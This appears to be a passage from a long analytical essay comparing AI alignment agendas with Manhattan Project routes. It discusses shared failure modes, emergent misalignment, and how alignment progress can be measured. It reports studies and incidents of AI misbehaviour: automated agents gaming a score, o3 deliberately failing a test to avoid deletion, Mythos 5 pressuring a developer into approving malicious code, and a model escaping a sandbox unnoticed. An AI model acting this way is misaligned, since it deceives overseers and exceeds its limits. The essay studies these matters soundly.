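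Methods can share other things too. Developers can use the same constitution to train a model and to grade it. Google DeepMind's plan proposes using amplified oversight first to provide feedback in training and then as the more capable monitor once the model is in use.

But an alignment method can also undo the work of the one before it, whereas uranium enriched to 12 percent at one plant did not lose that enrichment at the next. Dung and Mai cite experiments by Betley and colleagues, who took models that had already been through standard alignment training and fine-tuned them on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A developer who adds another round of training therefore has to repeat the earlier safety tests.

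Checks on AI models have a further weakness that the uranium measurements at Oak Ridge did not. If developers use a monitor's output as a training signal, the model may learn to evade the monitor while keeping the behaviour that triggered it. Dung and Mai raise this risk for methods that train on a model's internal representations, and Google DeepMind's team has developed a framework for deciding when training on the chain of thought is safe.

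Some agendas do not fit the current process. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. This assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, but pretraining supplies most of the abilities before alignment starts. Debate in its original form makes the same assumption, although Dung and Mai think developers might add it with few extra resources, by replacing the human judge with an AI evaluator or by using only a small amount of debate training. Shah and Farquhar's oversight team spends most of its effort on practical experiments with debate but has not yet published them. Scientist AI would need its own models, trained from scratch in a different way. It has the best chance of joining the existing process as a separate guardrail, because it would then only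 have to pass on a verdict about an agent's proposed action.

### Joining a few agendas or starting many

Alignment researchers have long argued about whether newcomers should join existing agendas or start their own. Those who favour joining point out that people with separate visions of how to solve alignment rarely build on one another's work. In the starkest version of this argument, every vision would succeed after thirty researcher-years of work. If the work could be divided perfectly, thirty researchers pursuing one vision would finish in a year, but if each pursued a different vision, none would have succeeded by then.

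The usual reply is that thirty years is the wrong assumption, because some visions may succeed much sooner. Nobody knows which, so trying more of them improves the odds that one succeeds early. The strength of this reply depends on how far the best idea is likely to exceed the average one. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the expected best only modestly, from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, the expected best can grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Scientific ideas are probably closer to the second case, which favours starting many. But parallel attempts don't help if every one of them needs more years than remain.

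Others reject the idea that one vision will win. They argue that any sound method developers put into practice makes a good outcome more likely, and that with powerful AI close, researchers should strengthen existing methods and persuade companies to adopt them. This argument for defence in depth treats agendas as components and checks, whereas people who want many new agendas usually think of them as substitutes for one another. The two sides are therefore often recommending different things for different parts of the field.

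The evidence since then is inconclusive. Google DeepMind's team has moved towards joining routes by shifting to work that can go into Gemini. But the *Shallow Review* still counted about 70 agendas across the wider field at the end of 2025, several with fewer than five people, and estimated that the field was growing by about 20 percent a year. In a quotation at the end of the review, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, describes a decade in which research partnerships started with a sense of common purpose and slowly drifted apart. He adds that separate lines of work among close colleagues had recently begun to converge. If that happens often, starting many agendas wastes less than the thirty-year example implies, because some of what people learn on separate paths turns out to be shared.

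## Would the agendas fail together?

The uranium and plutonium routes shared few causes of failure because they relied on different physics and machinery. Most alignment methods act on models that companies have built in much the same way, so one false assumption could undermine several methods at once. Dung and Mai tried to work out how far the methods share causes of failure.

Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, and disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is 10 percent, the same as for one safeguard. Even a 1 percent chance of some condition that defeats all ten at once makes the chance of disaster at least 1 percent, a hundred million times higher than if the failures were independent.

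### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai asked whether each of seven conditions would give each of seven methods a non-negligible chance of failing. The methods are RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification, Scientist AI and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai chose conditions that could threaten many methods. They left out, for example, the possibility that falsehoods are easier to defend than truths, because it would affect only debate.

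A safe method gives no protection if developers find it too expensive to use. They may reject Scientist AI because it gives up capability, and iterated amplification because it needs so much human labour. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering are cheap, and RLHF also makes a better product. Debate needs several models, many rounds and a human judge, but there may be cheaper versions, so it is unclear whether developers would reject it too.

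Methods that need the judge to keep up with the model fail when capability is very high or rises suddenly. RLHF is the clearest case, since its judges are human. No one has shown that RLAIF works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model it trains. Weak-to-strong training uses each generation of models to supervise the next, so it fails if capability jumps too far between generations. Debate should keep working for longer, but at some point the judge would be unable to follow the arguments. Representation engineering works directly on the mechanisms inside a model, so the model's level of ability should matter less. In iterated amplification, the human supervisor largely determines which skills the model acquires.

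A model that learns early to fake good behaviour could mislead anyone who trains it on that behaviour. It might also trick representation engineers, who start work only after the model has its abilities. Debate does better because training rewards an opponent for exposing a dishonest model, and Scientist AI would have no goals to conceal.

Collusion requires at least two AI systems. In RLAIF the model could collude with its evaluator, in debate the two debaters could collude against the judge, and weak-to-strong training also involves several models. RLHF avoids the problem because its raters are human.

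Four of the methods train an ordinary pretrained model on feedback or labels. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, threatens all four. They also rely on work being substantially easier to evaluate than to do. The last condition, dangerous generalisation, occurs when a model behaves well in training but badly elsewhere. It threatens every method except Scientist AI, which does not depend on alignment training.

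In the table, a dash means that they do not count the condition as a failure mode.

| Method | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | At risk | At risk | – | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| RLAIF | – | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |
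| Weak-to-strong training | – | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Debate | Unclear | At risk | – | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Representation engineering | – | – | At risk | – | – | – | At risk |
| Scientist AI | At risk | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | At risk | – | – | – | – | – | At risk |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have the same failure modes in the table, and RLHF differs only on collusion. A company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but both sacrifice a lot of performance or require a lot of labour.

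Dung and Mai think the best affordable way to hedge is to combine debate with representation engineering, because the only failure mode they share is dangerous generalisation. But the two methods' other failure modes may be linked. Debate fails if the debaters collude, and representation engineering fails if the model learned early to deceive. A model that has learned to deceive its trainers seems more likely than most to collude with a copy of itself, so early deception could make both methods fail.

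### How far to trust the table

The two authors based the entries on their own reasoning, ran no experiments, and call the analysis exploratory. A yes-or-no entry cannot show how likely a condition is, so a remote possibility counts as much as an effect that researchers have already produced in the laboratory. Two methods may both be at risk from a jump in capability but fail at very different levels of capability.

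Their text and table disagree in places. In the table, early deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, but according to the text, models working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting them would raise the method's failure modes from two to four. Scientist AI's exposure to capability jumps is unclear in the table but a failure mode in the text. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed analysis both list dangerous generalisation as a failure mode, but the later discussion gives early deception as its only weakness among the five conditions used to compare it with debate.

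They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and controls on what a model can do, which they see as promising additional layers. The companies' published plans rely heavily on those layers. Some might fail independently of training, since a limit on a model's file access works whatever the model has learned. Others would have their own failure modes, such as models detecting that they are being tested.

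A different criticism is that the analysis suits accidents better than adversaries, because a capable misaligned system could look for a moment when several unrelated safeguards were weak. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of stacking many techniques, concedes that a powerful enough system might break them all at once. It argues that the system would not know exactly which defences were in place. That helps only as long as developers can keep the details secret, and they publish much of their safety research.

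### Emergent misalignment as a shared failure

Of the seven conditions, researchers have tested emergent misalignment most thoroughly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families on insecure code, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned, as in the original experiments by Betley and colleagues. Only two of the 12 open models did so in both of two training runs, and these were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in one run.

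They also found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. A developer can therefore often prevent this failure, but has to test for it during training.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, on 3,202 test items, using a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size did not predict the score, but all eight models were far below 200 billion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be partly due to its unusual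 design, because the fine-tuning method left part of the network unchanged. The study also used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

The two studies suggest that the entry "at risk" is too coarse. Companies built all the models by broadly similar methods, yet some got much worse and others barely changed. This is better for a hedge than if every model had failed in the same way. But the models differ in size, design and training data as well as in how developers aligned them, so neither study shows whether RLHF protects better than RLAIF, or whether either protects at all.

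Models with the same failure rate can also fail in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on a standard set of eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often deception. A safeguard that looked for hostile statements could miss a model that had mainly become dishonest.

Dung and Mai reasoned that representation engineering could defend against emergent misalignment by suppressing the internal "evil" persona that earlier research had linked to it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) checked whether different training data lead to the same internal change. In one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, training on bad medical advice and training on risky financial advice changed the model in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical.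 The similarity between medical advice and insecure code was about zero.

Using the direction from insecure code to correct the model trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, while the medical model's own direction reduced it. Representation engineering may therefore work well as a repair once developers know what went wrong, but less well as a general safeguard installed beforehand.

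RLHF relies on a reward model, a second model that learns which answers people prefer, and this model can fail too. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, one of them had scored the sound answer higher in every test pair. Afterwards it preferred harmful advice in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from seven other subjects, compared with about 10 percent in a control experiment with harmless training data.

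The corrupted reward model lost only about five points on a standard benchmark, although its score on the safety part fell by as much as 11 points. A company that downloaded it might see little wrong and pass the fault on to every model it trained. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with the corrupted scores, so that last step is untested. The bias was weaker outside advice-giving. On eight open-ended questions, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17 or 37 percent of pairs, depending on the training data.

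### When one safeguard weakens another

Defence in depth assumes that adding a layer does not damage the others. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a case where this assumption failed. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming a test. Then they trained it further, rewarding it for breaking those rules.

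In one experiment, researchers rewrote harmful requests as maths problems and rewarded models for answering them. After 60 training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests with constitution training and 82 percent without it. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. When the researchers kept rewarding good conduct on some of the other requests, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65 percent.

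Another experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. Constitution-trained models still learned to cheat, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. In the maths experiment, the constitution-trained models' written reasoning argued before 92 percent of their harmful answers that the rules they had learned did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34 percent of cases.

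Some of the training did last, since lying on a separate honesty test barely rose in the constitution-trained models after the maths experiment, compared with the original model. The experiment also used one small model and deliberately hostile training. The sequence is still realistic, because developers often add reinforcement learning after character training, and flawed tests can accidentally reward cheating.

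Some agendas could also fail together without any hostile training. RLAIF, weak-to-strong training, automated monitoring and debate with an AI judge all use one model to check another, which works badly if both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In another collection of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

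Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend and studied its effect on oversight. AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 percent, against 41 for the small Qwen model). Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, also gained most when the two models knew different things.

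Dung and Mai count deliberate collusion as a failure mode, but models with the same blind spots could miss the same errors without colluding. Both studies used models that are now old, and both measured errors in knowledge and reasoning rather than in values. Even so, a developer who buys a checker from a rival company should not assume that the checker's mistakes will be unrelated to those of the developer's own model.

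### The case for different assumptions

Researchers argued for variety before language models dominated the field. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, sorted research by its assumptions, mainly by whether future general AI would resemble existing systems. Researchers who thought it would tended to run experiments on current systems, and those who did not tended to work on theory. Other divisions concerned whether to write down what a system should do or let it learn from data, and whether to build one unified system or many parts that could check one another.

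On this view, an agenda is worth funding if it covers a reasonable assumption that others neglect. Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a controversial theory group that was useful because no one else shared its combination of assumptions. The essay also suggested that grantmakers could filter proposals for quality and then choose by lottery. That would partly correct the tendency Dasgupta and Maskin described for competing researchers to choose projects that are too similar. Most of the cheap methods in the table assume that powerful AI will be much like today's language models. That assumption has held up so far, but if it fails, many agendas would fail with it.

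Supporters of neglected approaches suspect that the popular agendas are only a small share of the plausible ones, and they propose ideas such as copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy. In their illustration, if a hundred unexplored approaches each have a 1 percent chance of proving crucial, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. With a thousand, the chance is above 99 percent.

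That calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all of them need developers to accept a radically new design, and that the chance of this is 50 percent. If each approach has a 2 percent chance of working once developers accept the design, the chance that at least one of a hundred approaches succeeds is 43 percent instead of 63.

A 2026 version of the argument is that funders should look for people with different ideas of what the problem is, as well as funding different projects. On this view, strengthening democratic institutions counts as a bet on safety because it could improve how governments regulate AI. Such work doesn't depend on how models generalise from training. Dung and Mai also favour political action, since most of the methods they reviewed could fail if capabilities jump. But projects that start from different perspectives can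 still fail in the same way. If members of the public wrote a model's constitution instead of company staff, developers would still train the model on it in the same way, and RLAIF's weaknesses would remain.

### The case for convergence

Some researchers think it is a good sign when people who start from very different places end up working on the same problem. Their example is three theorists who all came to study abstraction and where the concepts people use to describe the world come from. If each judged that question to be the main bottleneck, moving one to a different problem for the sake of variety would waste what they had learned.

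Convergence can be evidence that the shared assumption is true. In the earlier example, five routes that depended on one assumption with a 50 percent chance of being true had a 49 percent chance of at least one success. If convergence justified raising the 50 percent to 80, that chance would rise to 79 percent, close to the 83 percent for independent routes. How much convergence should count depends on why it happened. Researchers who reached the same view through separate work provide good evidence for it. Those who read the same essays, work with the same models and apply to the same funders provide much less.

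Others object to seeking variety for its own sake. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argued that funders should diversify as hedge funds do. An investor who puts everything into one excellent stock each year, with a 5 percent risk of losing it all, will almost certainly be ruined within a century. Commenters replied that most charitable grants do not compound in this way, because their benefits go to the people they help and cannot be reinvested. They concluded that a funder should choose the grants with the highest expected value.

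That reply is right about compounding, but it does not refute the case for hedging. When one success is enough, the expected value of a grant depends on what else the funder has paid for, because a second success adds little. One commenter pointed out that an option can disappear if nobody funds it. The small implosion group at Los Alamos was valuable in the summer of 1944 partly because it already existed.

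The shared-cause formula can quantify these arguments. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have every failure mode in common. Suppose for simplicity that either would be enough if it worked. As illustrative inputs, suppose also that good behaviour in training has a 40 percent chance of carrying over to new situations, and that if it does, each method has a 75 percent chance of working. Either method alone then has a 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 0.4 × (1 − 0.25²), or 37.5 percent, compared with 51 percent if their failures were independent. Adding weak-to-strong training to RLAIF therefore raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points.

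Suppose the funder instead adds Scientist AI, which does not need that assumption. If it has a 10 percent chance of working, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 percent, so it adds almost as much as a method three times as likely to succeed. If it has a 2 percent chance, it adds only 1.4 points. With these inputs and equal costs, Scientist AI is the better addition only if its chance of success is above about 11 percent. That chance of success has to account for whether developers would accept a less capable system.

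## What would count as success, and could agendas be compared on it?

To choose between Scientist AI and a second training method, as in that last example, a funder needs an estimate of each one's chance of success. The committees that advised Groves also had to make estimates, many of them wrong. But they estimated the same things for every route: how much fissile material it would produce, how pure it would be, and by what date.

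Managers used that shared success criterion to compare routes while work was under way and to tell when they had finished.

### What the criterion did in the 1940s

Lewis's engineers compared the routes this way in November 1942. In their monthly targets, 600 grams of plutonium counted for about as much as a kilogram of uranium-235, so they could compare the piles' estimated cost of $100 million with $150 million for gaseous diffusion. The electromagnetic method needed 22,000 cells for the same output, which would have cost about $2 billion at the per-cell price of their proposed 110-cell plant. The final costs were very different, but Lawrence could answer the committee by arguing about how many grams each cell would produce, and a working plant would eventually settle the question.

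It was harder to say how much material would be enough, because the Chicago physicists' estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten. The criterion also left out plutonium-240, which ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb. Tests of samples from the pilot pile revealed this problem in 1944, and the Trinity test later showed that implosion worked.

Alignment researchers would need a measure for each job, and the second is harder. One explosion proved that a plutonium bomb could work, but no single event can prove that a model will never do something disastrous. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations. A model that takes a million actions a day could still fail up to about 3,000 times daily, or more often if real use differs from the tests.

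### Four candidate measures

Behavioural tests are the most widely used measure. Testers give a model chances to misbehave, such as by cheating on a task, and count how often it does. Some use an AI auditor such as Petri, which tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. These tests can score any method that yields a finished model, regardless of the theory behind it.

OpenAI has an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported on 29 September that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more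 likely to overstep its limits to finish a task.

The tests therefore compared one model with its predecessors and stopped a release. They could not by themselves show which part of the model's training was at fault, so they did not rank alignment methods. Jackson also objects to a private company making such a decision. OpenAI set the standard for its own model and decided whether the model met it, whereas in 1942 the Military Policy Committee and Lewis's reviewers judged work that others were doing, although three of the four reviewers came from DuPont.

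A second measure is how well auditors find flaws that other researchers have planted. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that graded it and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams of auditors uncovered the aim, with the help of interpretability tools and searches through the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. Audits like this can rank detection methods because the organisers know the right answer. They show less about flaws that arise by themselves, which may be harder to find than the ones researchers know how to plant.

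Weak-to-strong training has a score of its own, the performance gap recovered. It compares a strong model trained by a weak teacher with the same model trained on correct answers:

(score with the weak teacher's labels − weak teacher's own score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's own score).

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent if it learned from correct answers. If it reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a score of 0.75. Researchers can calculate this score only when somebody has the correct answers, so they could not calculate it for the models the method is meant for, which surpass all human judges.

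A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A developer might use one to argue that an AI model cannot cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that its training has made it trustworthy. A safety case can draw on evidence from any agenda, so it comes closest to a test of whether the work is finished. But its conclusion is a judgement, and two safety cases that rest on different premises cannot be compared on a common scale.

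| Measure | What it can score | What it leaves out | Could it show that the work is done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Any training method that yields a finished model | Theory, designs nobody has built, failures nobody has a test for | No, since the model may behave differently in use |
| Audits of planted flaws | Interpretability, monitoring and other ways of detecting problems | Training methods and theory | Only for flaws like the planted ones |
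| Performance gap recovered | Ways of training on weak supervision | Everything else | No, since it needs correct answers |
| Safety cases | Evidence from any agenda, including proofs | Any ranking of agendas | Yes, for one system in one setting, if reviewers accept the premises |

Theory-led work is the hardest to assess. A proof is right or wrong, which is a firmer standard than any test score, but a correct theorem about debate or agency may rest on assumptions that no real system meets. Agent foundations research can run for years without producing anything that could be scored on the first three measures. Scientist AI has a similar problem until somebody builds a version capable enough to test.

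### Many ideas against one score

Where a common score exists, researchers have begun to use AI agents to search for methods that raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the weak-to-strong problem, with a very small open model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

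That score came from a benchmark of chat answers. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another strong one worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods with Anthropic's production systems and Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely. Their result doesn't show whether the idea is bad or they implemented it badly.

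The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The scoring system accepted unlimited submissions, so an agent could change its answer to one question, see whether its score rose, and learn the correct answer. On coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it was right, which bypassed the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Uranium plants could not raise their output figures this way, because a chemist could weigh the product and measure its enrichment.

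Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, ran a larger study with stronger defences. They picked ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents proposed training methods for each failure, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

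The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, and combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53 percent. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

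The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap, for flattery, to 96 percent, for exploiting loopholes in a task. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to others, so a single number for the field could mislead funders.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise an idea after seeing its score, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an hour of an agent's work cost about $4, against $150 for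 a researcher's, so the agents could make many more attempts for the same money.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri's audits, compared with 72 percent for the finished Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising against those same audits, so the two figures are less comparable than they look.

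These studies are also experiments in parallel funding, and their results conflict on how much variety helps. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting direction, the group improved faster and reached a higher score than agents left to choose for themselves, which soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no link between the breadth of the search and its results, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The agents in Chen's study had all read the same survey of earlier work, and they converged strongly; for flattery, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one approach.

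A hedge needs variety. If further training later defeats the approach that most of the 200 or so methods for reducing flattery share, those methods would probably fail together. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the experiments by Khursheed and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, and benchmark scores stayed as high or rose. On Petri's audits, the novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against flattery. So a funder can get variety with little loss in score, but cannot expect novel methods to do better every time.

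Cheating was rarer than in the earlier study. The monitors found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though they may have missed some. In most of the 39, agents resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported.

Chen and colleagues left out scalable oversight and other problems that are hard to score. They also point out that some dangerous failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to measure, and that others may appear only when a model works for days. Automated search will therefore speed up the agendas whose progress can already be scored, and the rest may look slower even if they address the more dangerous problems.

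### When a model knows it is being tested

A deeper weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank explainer, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test and a hidden note warning that high scorers faced deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. A model that can hide its abilities this way might also hide its intentions. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that can deceive and can recognise a test could look harmless during evaluation and act differently after release.

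Recent models often reason about whether they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, British testers examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 percent of runs it considered whether it might be in an evaluation. They also found a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that the evaluator was reading the model's chain of thought.

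A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, looked in Anthropic's report on the model for evidence that it had acted on it. Anthropic's investigators had used interpretability tools on transcripts of its automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But the report gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results for it.

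One small experiment measured the effect directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the label's effect was large enough to change how the two models compare, since cheating fell from 57 to 34 percent between them without the label and from 53 to 7 percent with it.

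Professional evaluators have the same difficulty explaining an improvement. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts during a UK AISI security test to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. The two possible explanations are better training and a better ability to notice the test. This is the central question for comparing alignment agendas, because only the first explanation would be evidence for the training method.

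Evaluators can respond by watching models in ordinary use as well as in tests, but that is becoming harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could do this only for problems of up to about six minutes. Monitors that rely on written reasoning can't check how a model reached such answers.

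In another of these tests, 凤凰网 reports, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. The monitor could see only their actions. Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, but these results make safety cases that rely on monitoring weaker than they were a year ago, though UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitors as a core part of oversight.

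Access to a model's internals may help, because researchers can look for signs that the model believes it is being tested, or try to suppress that belief during the test. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access if governments are to check companies' claims. Interpretability could therefore improve the measure used to judge other agendas, as well as being an agenda itself.

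### Could an official tell good agendas from bad?

Some participants in alignment forums doubt that any official could compare the agendas. They imagine one company reporting that its model rarely uses offensive language, another that its model cannot yet deceive people, and a third promising to have its AI systems solve alignment or inform on one another. All these claims might be true, but they are about different things, and an official with no accepted theory could not say which company should be allowed to go ahead.

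For about two years after Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of atomic bombs, physicists pressed for money and the government mostly ordered reviews. Vannevar Bush was an engineer and inventor with a good eye for strange new ideas, but he had few independent experts to ask, because fission was so new. The people who told him that the bomb mattered were also asking him to fund their work. In 1941 he added engineers to the review committee, hoping for practical estimates of time and cost. Arthur Compton recalled that they refused to give any, saying there weren't enough data. Compton then suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and none of them objected.

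The time estimate was right, since the first bombs were ready in under four years, but the cost estimate was several times too low. With so little to go on, Bush's preference for cheap experiments before a large commitment looks sensible, even if it delayed the project by months. His approach worked because the physicists agreed on what the experiments had to show. Fermi's *k* had to rise above one, and an official could follow its progress without understanding nuclear physics. Alignment researchers have not agreed on any such number.

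A measure can be too weak to show that an agenda works and still be good enough to show that one doesn't. Suppose an official thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time, and an unsafe one passes 60 percent of the time because it often recognises the test. This test awareness means that a pass raises the chance that the model is safe only from 50 to 61 percent, but a failure still lowers it to 11 percent.

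The investigation of the July incident supports treating failures this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On good behaviour, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rightly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

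Partial measures have already eliminated some options. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, and Google DeepMind moved its interpretability team away from sparse autoencoders because of mostly negative results on practical tasks. The second case is more useful to a funder because it concerned a research method rather than a single model. It resembles the 1942 decision on the centrifuge, when Westinghouse's troubles justified spending the money elsewhere, though they did not prove that any other route would work.

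A failed test can also mislead. Bothe's test of graphite may have misled the Germans, and the centrifuge, which the Manhattan Project dropped, later became the best method of enrichment. An official who drops an agenda based on partial measures would be wise to ask another team for a second attempt and to keep a few people working on the agenda.

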